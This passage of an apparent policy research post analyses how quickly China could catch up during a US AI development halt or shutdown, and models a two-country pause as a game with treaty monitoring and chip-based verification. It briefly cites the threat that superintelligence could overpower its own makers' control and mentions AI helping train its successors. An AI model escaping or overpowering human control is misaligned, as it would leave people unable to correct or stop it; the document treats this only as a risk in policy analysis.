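The superpowers could tolerate France's nuclear tests because France was so far behind them. If the United States stopped developing AI on its own, China would be the obvious holdout, and its best models trail the American ones by only months. China might gain better models, a larger economy, or more military and hacking power, but one of these would not guarantee the others. A country can have the best model and make little use of it, or grow its economy quickly with year-old models.

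Nearly all estimates of how fast China would catch up assume that the United States stops developing new AI but keeps using the systems it has. In a full shutdown, the United States would turn those systems off too, so China would also have more AI in use from the first day.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By that score, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14 months.

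Most other estimates from 2026 are similar. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated six to eight months (Froman and McGuire, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). Later in the year, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because American companies were making their models harder to copy and Chinese companies were losing access to chips abroad.

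Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, concluded in April that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) traces that figure to the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Voters can like two models about equally even if one is much better at programming tasks that take a week. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year (The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). Neither percentage converts directly into the number of months between the two countries.

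The estimates in months also have problems. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, a score of 145.3, with an uncertainty range of 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the scores of both a small model that OpenAI released in January 2025 and its much stronger GPT-5.2 from December.

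All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. After a halt, the forward-looking gap is the one that matters. It could be longer than the backward-looking gap if the follower has been relying on the leader's work, or shorter if the follower is speeding up.

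### How much China gains from American work

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The first number relies largely on Epoch AI's average. The second draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that starts from computing power.

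IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how much extra computing has improved models in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's output.

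American companies use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese company can skip much of that work through distillation, which means collecting the American models' answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

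It is harder to say how many months distillation saves. IFP relied partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, training a small model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The stronger model was DeepSeek's own best, so the experiment shows that distillation works but not how close it could bring a company to a rival's best models. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same sixteenfold ratio and a gap of six and a half months, but these figures may come from the same estimates, in which case they add little support.

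Distillation is only one form of diffusion. ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit from diffusion is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies also wait for training data and practice tasks to become cheaper, read about American techniques, and sometimes steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Merely learning that something is possible can persuade other laboratories to put serious effort into it.

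Some people think these estimates exaggerate China's dependence. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation, or training a new model on the output of leading ones, is a good start, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Moonshot said the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes rather than distillation (Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies have made real advances in efficiency, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin.

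American efforts to stop distillation may provide a better test of IFP's estimate. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that would support the estimate but not prove it, because the United States also restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres in the same months.

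### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan works out how long a leader that halts would stay ahead. Let G be the gap between the two countries' best models, and G₀ its size on the day the leader halts. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, and diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap. The gap therefore closes at a rate of a + dG, which falls as G shrinks because there is less left to copy.

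That speed equals d × (G + a/d), so the quantity G + a/d shrinks at the constant rate d. After t months the gap is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

The follower catches up when G reaches zero, which happens when e^(dt) = 1 + dG₀/a. Writing u for dG₀/a, the speed of diffusion relative to the follower's own research on the day of the halt, gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/d

To compare this with the lead as people usually measure it, suppose the follower had been keeping pace before the halt. Both countries were then moving at a + dG₀, so the leader was G₀/(a + dG₀) months ahead. Dividing the catch-up time by that lead gives

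T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

A six-month lead lasts six months if u is close to zero (a ratio of 1) and 12 months if u is about 3.9 (a ratio of 2). In the second case, diffusion provides 80% of the follower's progress before the halt and closes about 13% of the gap each month. The table shows the gap over time for this case, measured in months of progress at the leader's pace before the halt.

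| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, as a share of the leader's former speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. It needs another six months to close the rest, because by then it has to do most of the work itself.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and worked backwards to the share of China's progress that would have to come from diffusion. For a four-month lead to last 12 months, that share would have to be 94%, and for an eight-month lead, 58%. The formula explains how a six-month lead could last a year, but it doesn't establish whether China depends on diffusion that much. The six-month lead would last a little over eight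 months if diffusion supplied only half of China's progress, and about 19 months if it supplied 95%.

A different calculation, using IFP's figures, suggests a similar answer. If Chinese companies would be 13 months behind today using only their own resources, they should reach today's American frontier with those resources in about 13 months, provided that their computing and methods improved as fast as the American companies' had. They could reach it sooner in a development halt, because American models would still be on sale and they could keep copying them.

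The two approaches disagree more about what would happen if all copying stopped. Gan's simple follower would then need about 29 months, because its own research runs at a fifth of the leader's old speed and never gets faster. IFP's estimate would still be about 13 months. The time gained by cutting off distillation therefore depends on how quickly Chinese research would improve without it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) likewise argue that the important number is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's abilities into what it produces at home and what it gets from the United States.

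### If the leader only slows down

A leader that keeps working at a reduced speed, v, adds to the gap while the follower closes it. The gap then moves towards

(v − a)/d

If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, the follower never overtakes it. If the leader advances more slowly, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches its final goal first.

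In the example above, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's former speed. A leader that slowed to half speed would therefore stay ahead, but its lead, measured in progress at its old speed, would shrink from six months towards about two. If it then halted completely, the follower would need only about seven months to catch up instead of 12. A leader that slowed to a tenth of its old speed would lose its lead after about 16 months.

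Gan also considers a version in which computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. In this version, the leader can stay ahead by devoting only 0.86% of its computing power to stronger models, instead of the usual 50%. The figure is this low because Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of progress, and that the follower's own research would run at 13% of the leader's full speed even with an equally good model. A leader that devoted 0.5% could lose its lead after about 20 months.

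ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead. If a sixteenfold computing advantage adds 13 months to that lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, halving the advantage would shorten the lead by only about three months. American companies could also keep building models but wait another six months before releasing them. Chinese companies would then have to wait six more months to copy each one, so the gap might hardly change. This would delay the release of stronger models but not their development. Neither measure is a halt, so ChinaTalk's conclusion does not show that America could stop for several years and remain ahead.

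### How China could catch up sooner

If China stole a copy of an American company's best model, it would close the gap at once. The formula does not account for this, because it treats diffusion as a steady flow. A halt might make theft more tempting, since a model that would normally be out of date in six months would remain the best in the world until someone built a better one. It would also give thieves more time to steal the model.

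AI could also speed up China's research. Chinese models would get better at programming as they approached the American level, and could then help build the next model faster. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the Chinese company MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. However, researchers at Chinese laboratories have suggested that AI systems able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies dependent on distillation won't have.

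The Chinese government could also put more of the country's chips into a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%, and warns that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its computing power better than the United States did. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. China is unlikely to match America's computing power soon, but an American halt would give it a strong reason to pool its chips.

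Chinese companies would probably adapt in other ways too. Zhang Yiming, who founded TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has barred the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was to avoid angering the White House, and another was that copying would help ByteDance catch up but make it hard to get ahead. ByteDance has fallen behind some of its rivals as a result, but it might lose less than they would if there were no new American models to copy.

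### How much larger China's economy could become

Better models could help China's economy outgrow America's. Suppose two economies start the same size, and the one that has halted AI development grows by 2% a year. The table shows how large the other becomes relative to it.

| Growth of the country that continues | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1% larger | 5% larger | 10% larger |
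| 12% a year | 10% larger | 60% larger | 2.5 times as large |
| 30% a year | 27% larger | 3.4 times as large | 11 times as large |

At 3% growth, a five-year halt would lower US income somewhat but hardly change the country's position in the world. If the rate were 30%, China could spend several times as much as the United States on weapons, research and foreign aid. No large economy has ever grown that fast for five years. The higher rates would require AI that could replace human workers across most of the economy, as in the growth models that opponents of a pause rely on.

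So far there is little sign of this. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* that AI has greatly increased demand through data centre construction but has not yet had very large effects on productivity.

He also doubts that most of the economy needs the best model. He compares AI companies to carmakers that raise their cars' top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 or 500, which matters to racing drivers but doesn't benefit people who will never drive that fast. In his view, the effect on the wider economy will depend much more on how people use AI in their jobs than on which country built the leading model. Customers can also switch easily between models, which makes the first company to get ahead less likely to dominate the market.

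If Furman is right, halting development would hurt the American economy less than the race for the best model suggests, because American firms would still have years of work finding uses for the models they already had. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that China's national programmes aim to integrate AI into manufacturing, health care, science and education. China could therefore grow faster than the United States by putting existing models to better use, whether or not the United States halted development.

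Furman's comparison works less well if future AI is more like a driverless car than a faster one. A model that does a whole job could be worth far more than one that does 90% of it and leaves a person to check the rest. Furman was also discussing which country reaches a given level of AI first, where a follower a few months behind soon reaches it too. In a halt lasting several years, American AI would stay at the same level while China's kept improving.

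A delay would also put the United States further behind economically if growth kept speeding up. If two countries are on the same path and one is a year behind, the leader's economy is 3% larger when growth is 3% and 30% larger when growth reaches 30%. China has been catching up through diffusion, and a late restart would leave America permanently behind only if it could never do the same. Furman thinks that it is almost impossible to stop knowledge about AI from spreading and that Americans will learn from Chinese discoveries too.

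American companies could lose a great deal of revenue in a halt without Chinese companies gaining the same amount. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because most of them give their best models away.

### Hacking, weapons and nuclear deterrence

Furman does think that being first matters for cybersecurity and espionage. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, and a slightly better model may find one that a slightly worse model cannot. The value of a hacking model therefore depends on how good the other side's models are, whereas a model that helps a doctor read scans is useful however good the Chinese one is.

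Claude Mythos is an example of how quickly such an advantage could fade. Its hacking ability had alarmed officials in Washington since spring 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu promised an equally good Chinese model by the end of that year, while the think tank IAPS expected one by February 2027. Either date would put China somewhat further behind in hacking than on most general tests. But if America had halted development after Mythos, it could have expected to lose its advantage in less than a year. In that time it could have used Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own software, and those fixes would keep some of their value after China caught up.

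Elbaum points out that American military systems such as Project Maven, which analyses intelligence, depend on models from commercial companies, and that the armed forces have to test these models and build them into their equipment before they gain any advantage on the battlefield. This work could take longer than the time gap between the two countries' models. During a development halt, the Pentagon could continue it with the models it already had.

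Nuclear weapons limit what a lead in AI could achieve. James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even human-level AI would not let one country destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its controls off computer networks. China therefore could not safely invade the United States, however good its AI or large its economy.

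This is more reassuring about America's survival than about its influence. Nuclear weapons have never stopped countries from stealing secrets, sabotaging computers or putting pressure on smaller neighbours. A China with much better AI could do more of all three without giving the United States a reason to risk nuclear war. Fearon worries more that AI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. An American halt would not remove that danger while other countries continued.

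Leaders might also act on a mistaken fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that a government could attack a rival's AI project because it believed the rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, even if this were technically impossible. Such fears could end an American halt long before China caught up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and American policy appeared to be based on the idea that a larger lead was always better. A government that thinks this way may consider a 12-month lead too small at the start of a halt and far too small six months later.

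Furman says the argument that America can't slow down because of China is partly sincere and partly a convenient excuse. He met many people in China who were worried about AI safety, so China might not continue at full speed. But if the United States stopped alone, it would still have to plan for the possibility that China would.

### What a full shutdown would change

If the United States shut down its AI models, its lead would be of no use until it switched them back on. A Chinese model six months behind the best American one is still far better than no model. China would immediately have the advantage in AI actually in use, though how long it needed to catch up would still affect what happened after a restart.

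The same is true of output. If a shutdown reduced American output by 10%, as in the earlier example of an economy with a 5% AI share, an equally large economy that kept its AI on would immediately be 11% larger. If it then grew by 3% a year while America grew by 2%, it would be 17% larger after five years, compared with 5% under a development halt. American firms would recover some of the loss as people took over the work AI had been doing, but they might lose customers to foreign competitors and find it hard to win them back.

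Furman's argument is less reassuring here because it depends on Americans having models that are good enough for most work, and a shutdown would take those away. The military would lose its models too unless the government exempted it. An exemption would protect the country against a sudden loss of military power, but it would allow some of the most dangerous uses of AI to continue.

Chinese companies could not immediately serve everyone who had lost access to an American model. McGuire notes that running Kimi K3 takes advanced chips, and that American firms make almost all of them. But customers in other countries could download Chinese open models and run them on chips they already owned, so some would switch quickly.

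A shutdown, unlike a development halt, would stop Chinese companies from sending questions to American models and training on the answers. They would still have the answers they had already collected, published research, and any open American models they had downloaded. Losing access would not slow them much if Beren is right about distillation, but it could delay them by months if IFP is right. Even then, they would be the only ones with the latest models in use during those months.

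## A two-country pause as a game: how long cooperation pays

If China and the United States stopped developing AI at the same time, neither would lose ground to the other. But each government would know that it could gain by secretly continuing, and would suspect that its rival knew this too. Game theory can help work out when both would keep such an agreement, and one recent model gives the month in which it would fail. The answers depend heavily on how much each country values the possible outcomes, and researchers disagree about those values.

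### Why researchers disagree about the payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a careful pace or a faster one that puts less effort into safety. The country that succeeds first gets A and the other gets B, which is normally less. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls below half, to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as war or loss of control.

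A country whose rival is being careful will therefore accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a country that is careful alone has a 30% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 1, each accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers the payoff by 2, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is, as in a trust dilemma.

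Caution doesn't help a country in either case once its rival has accelerated, because the danger is there anyway and the careful country only lowers its own chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring speed until countries share a view of the danger and have some way to coordinate. They show what follows if leaders think the prize is worth more than the danger, but not that it is.

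*The Manhattan Trap* argues that nobody can consistently expect superintelligence to make A enormous without making c enormous too. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other army. To do that, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents and improve too fast for any rival to keep up. But its makers would then have little time to learn how to control it, and if they failed, it could overpower their own army too. Abraham and colleagues treat A and c as independent, though they accept that a link between them could change the result.

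*The Manhattan Trap* assigns example payoffs to its trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two values, which would contradict its text.) With these payoffs, a country should stop if it thinks the chance that its rival has stopped too is more than one in nine, so even poor inspections might be enough. If it valued a joint stop at 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

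The disagreement is partly about how AI will develop. If its military benefits arrive gradually, other states can probably keep up, and the argument that a large prize must bring a large danger no longer applies. A lead might still be commercially valuable, in which case the first inequality could favour speed. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the case for racing assumes a rival is already racing or soon will be.

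Leaders' beliefs also matter. A government that thinks fears about AI are overblown, as President Trump does, would set c close to zero and accelerate, even if *The Manhattan Trap* is right about the real danger.

Gan makes the less hopeful assumption that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would cheat if it were sure of getting away with it. Cooperation then depends on monitoring, which both countries must be willing to pay for.

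### What monitoring has to achieve

In Gan's example, the two countries consider a 36-month pause in AI development. Each values its survival at 1 and full control over the future at another 4, so if they end up sharing control equally, each has 1 + 2 = 3 to lose. A catastrophe would destroy all of this, and the chance of one is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

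| The country | Its rival | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances undetected | Pauses | 80% of 5, minus 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 90% of 3, minus 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Advances | 60% of 3, minus 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances undetected | 80% of 1, minus 0.2 | 0.6 |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Of that, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs. But a country that cheats without being noticed gets another 0.7.

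The countries agree on a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a secret project if there were one. Each country pays 27 × m for it. If inspectors find the project in time, the honest country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0, the value of a race. The threat to restart is believable because the honest country would also get 1.0, compared with 0.6 if it waited.

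"In time" means within the response window, w. When the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, less any delay in restarting. The follower escapes notice for that long with probability e^(−mw), so it keeps to the agreement if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w

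At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so m has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within those 12 months. That is enough to deter cheating because the cheater risks 1.5 to gain 0.7.

The pause must also be worth more than a race after each country has paid for monitoring. Neither will spend more than 1.5 on it, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, which Gan calculates as 6.89 months and calls the critical window.

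Monitoring can deter a country from cheating without reliably stopping it if it tries. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring both countries were willing to pay for, an advance that began on the first day would succeed 51% of the time. A government that had misjudged its rival's payoffs would therefore probably learn of its mistake too late. The agreement could also fail without any cheating, because both countries racing is still an equilibrium in this game, and suspicion alone could start a race.

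### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, companies keep installing chips to serve customers and do safety research. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's calculations of catch-up time, research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that began to cheat two years into the pause would have four times the research capacity it had on the first day. Its catch-up time would fall only by about half, from 12 months to 5.74 months, because it would gain no more than before from copying the leader's frozen model.

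| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the countries stop being willing to bear the burden of inspections in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but neither country would accept the burden. Nobody could foresee this by comparing the two countries' best models, because the gap between them would be the same as on the first day.

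In this model, the agreement weakens only because the number of chips grows, so a treaty that also froze that number would remove the problem. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, although a pause would probably discourage companies from buying as many chips. If computing power doubled every three months instead, cooperation would end in month 10.9.

### What would make it last longer

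Most of the other assumptions matter at least as much. Each row of the next table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
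| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

If monitoring costs half as much, the three-year pause lasts almost as long as planned. By month 31.8, a follower that started cheating wouldn't have time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable. In Gan's main example, the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's speed. If the agreement required the follower to match the leader's speed, and inspectors could confirm that it did, the risk of catastrophe over a three-year pause would fall by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. A country that cheated would lose this benefit, so cheating also becomes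 less attractive.

Slow restarts are dangerous because they use up the response window. With 12 months of catch-up time and a critical window of 6.89 months, a delay of just over five months would prevent the agreement from starting. The United States needed longer than that to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet breach of 1961.

An agreement between close rivals is harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, well short of the critical window. Halving the cost of monitoring would let that agreement start, but it would not last long. The follower must also expect to gain enough from the pause. If it thinks the leader would win 60% of control in a race, cooperation ends in month 2.9, because a joint pause that preserves the leader's advantage offers the follower less.

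A more dangerous race doesn't always help sustain cooperation either. The risks in the game are milder than in the rest of Gan's model, where a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the leader's threat to join it to deter cheating, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. If a race carried a 28% risk of catastrophe, the threat would work from the start, but the pause would be worth so little that cooperation would end within days.

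In *The Manhattan Trap*, by contrast, more danger always makes a joint stop easier to sustain, because neither country wants to race unless the other does. In Gan's model, the pause holds only if the race is dangerous enough that the countries want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that they would refuse to resume it.

### Adding the cost of lost output

Gan sets the cost of pausing at 0.2, a quarter of the cost of developing AI. That low figure suits a development halt, but a shutdown would cost more. The calculation below is new but uses Gan's formulas.

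Suppose that pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.7 instead of 0.2 and nothing else changes. A joint pause is then worth 2.0, only 1.0 more than a race, so each country will pay for at most 1.0/27, or 0.037, findings a month. Cheating is also more tempting, and deterring it takes ln(2.2/1.0)/w, or 0.788/w, findings a month, about twice as many as before. The critical window rises to about 21 months. The follower needs only 12 months to catch up, so the agreement fails from the start.

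| Cost of pausing | Value of a joint pause | Critical window in months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 | About month 12 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 10.9 | About month 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 13.6 | It can't start |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | It can't start |

The agreement can begin only if pausing lowers a country's payoff by less than about 0.44. Payoffs aren't measured in money, so we can't convert 0.44 into a percentage of GDP, but it is about 15% of the 3 that each country stands to lose in a catastrophe. If the reduction were 1.7, a joint pause would be no better than a race. Above 1.7, the countries would be in Deadlock, with nothing to gain from an agreement.

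The cost could also change during the pause. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.3 over the first year, because people lost patience or businesses lost customers abroad, cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If people learned to manage without AI, the cost would fall and the agreement might last longer.

One objection is that the calculation leaves the extra cost out of a cheater's payoff. A country secretly training a new model during a shutdown would have to keep its public AI services off, so its people would still lose the output. If we subtract the extra 0.5 from the cheater's payoff too, the critical window is about 14 months, still longer than the 12 months available, but the highest cost at which the agreement could begin rises from 0.44 to about 0.60.

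The agreement also fails if only one country faces the higher cost, since both have to accept the agreement. Large protests in one country against a shutdown could therefore worry the other. It would have reason to expect cheating and to ask for more inspections, just as its partner became less willing to pay for them.

Exempting the most valuable AI systems would make pausing cheaper but monitoring more expensive. Compensating firms would only move the loss to taxpayers, but it might still help the pause last, because a politician deciding whether to cheat may care more about angry employers than about total output.

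A second version of the RAND model also connects lost output with defection. The countries choose their pace repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI, and in the meantime they earn something from the AI they already have. Each promises to be careful until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Abraham and colleagues find that if AGI seems far away, this threat works as long as two careful countries earn more in the meantime than two racing ones.

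In a shutdown the opposite would probably be true, because returning to racing would also give people their AI back. The threat of racing would be weak unless both governments thought the danger was close. This applies the model beyond its purpose, since the careful countries in it are still developing AGI, only more slowly.

### How much the dates can tell us

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody knows what monitoring would cost either. Cooperation lasts nearly the whole three years at half the assumed price, and no time at all at double.

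The assumed price of monitoring also covers only resources such as money and staff. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. A country worried about this would accept less monitoring than it could afford.

The game is simpler than a real agreement in other ways. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, a country that has begun to cheat can't return to complying, and nobody renegotiates. False alarms would make cooperation harder. Repeated dealings between the same two governments might make it easier, since each would have future agreements to lose.

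It is also unclear why the follower would cheat at all. If it cheated from the first day and the leader didn't notice for 36 months, it would overtake the leader's frozen model after a year. But the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is much slower than the leader's.

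Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 to the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack the leader's computer systems. If only the final milestone counts, the follower gains little by cheating. The leader might still be tempted to cheat. If its secret project had to reach that milestone, Gan's formula implies that cooperation would last until about month 23.

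The game describes a development halt, but a shutdown would change several of its numbers. Suppose idle data centres halved the cost of monitoring, while lost output raised the cost of pausing to 0.7. Cooperation would then last until about month 5, by the same method. If restarting took two months, the agreement couldn't start.

### Whether faster verification would help

Some researchers think that hardware could shorten the time a cheater has before its rival responds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposal to attach a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had been doing, or refuse to run forbidden work. In their model, an agreement is stable if

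W × (1 − D) × q < 1

where 1 is the value of keeping the agreement, W is the value of winning a race, D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to defect goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. They consider a W of 1.5 and a D of 10% reasonable. Defection then pays only for a country that has at least a 74% chance of winning.

Near-real-time verification should keep q well below that. If the other country learns of the breach almost at once and restarts, the defector gains hardly any head start, and two equal rivals would each have about a 50% chance of winning. The argument is weaker for unequal rivals. By the same formula, a leading country that expected an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or the other side offered concessions.

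Aarne and Petrie think that chips that only report their use may support a more stable agreement than chips that block forbidden work. If one country found a way around the block, its rival's chips would stay locked until the rival found a way around it too. With reporting alone, the rival could use its own chips for the forbidden work as soon as it saw the breach. The resulting race would be sudden and dangerous, but fear of it might discourage defection.

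Their argument fails if a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive advantage, which they considered implausible in April 2025. It also applies only to chips that carry the device, so a country with a hidden stock of older chips could cheat without triggering a report.

Fast verification would also have to be cheap. To find a secret project within a month on average, Gan's countries would need one finding a month. At the assumed price, that would cost each of them 27, more than ten times what the whole pause is worth. The price would have to fall by about 94%. Automatic reports from chips might reduce it that much once the devices were in place, since inspectors would need to make far fewer visits.

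Aarne and Petrie also leave out the output that a country gives up while it keeps the agreement. If that loss reduced the agreement's value from 1 to about 0.67, a country with an even chance of winning would do as well by racing as by keeping the agreement. Immediate detection would not deter it from defecting, because its decision would no longer depend on getting a head start.

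## Two plans for an international halt, and how each handles holdouts and restarting

Governments that stop AI development together have to detect cheating and keep the halt from becoming so burdensome that they would rather race. Two detailed plans try to do both by leaving most existing AI running. Researchers at MIRI propose a halt that would last until people could build superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project proposes about ten years of slower development, including a five-year pause, partly because it expects a longer halt to collapse.

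### What MIRI's agreement would stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet.

The treaty would limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained. The table shows how long each amount of training would take on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the treaty would require any larger group to be kept at a monitored site.

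| Calculations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
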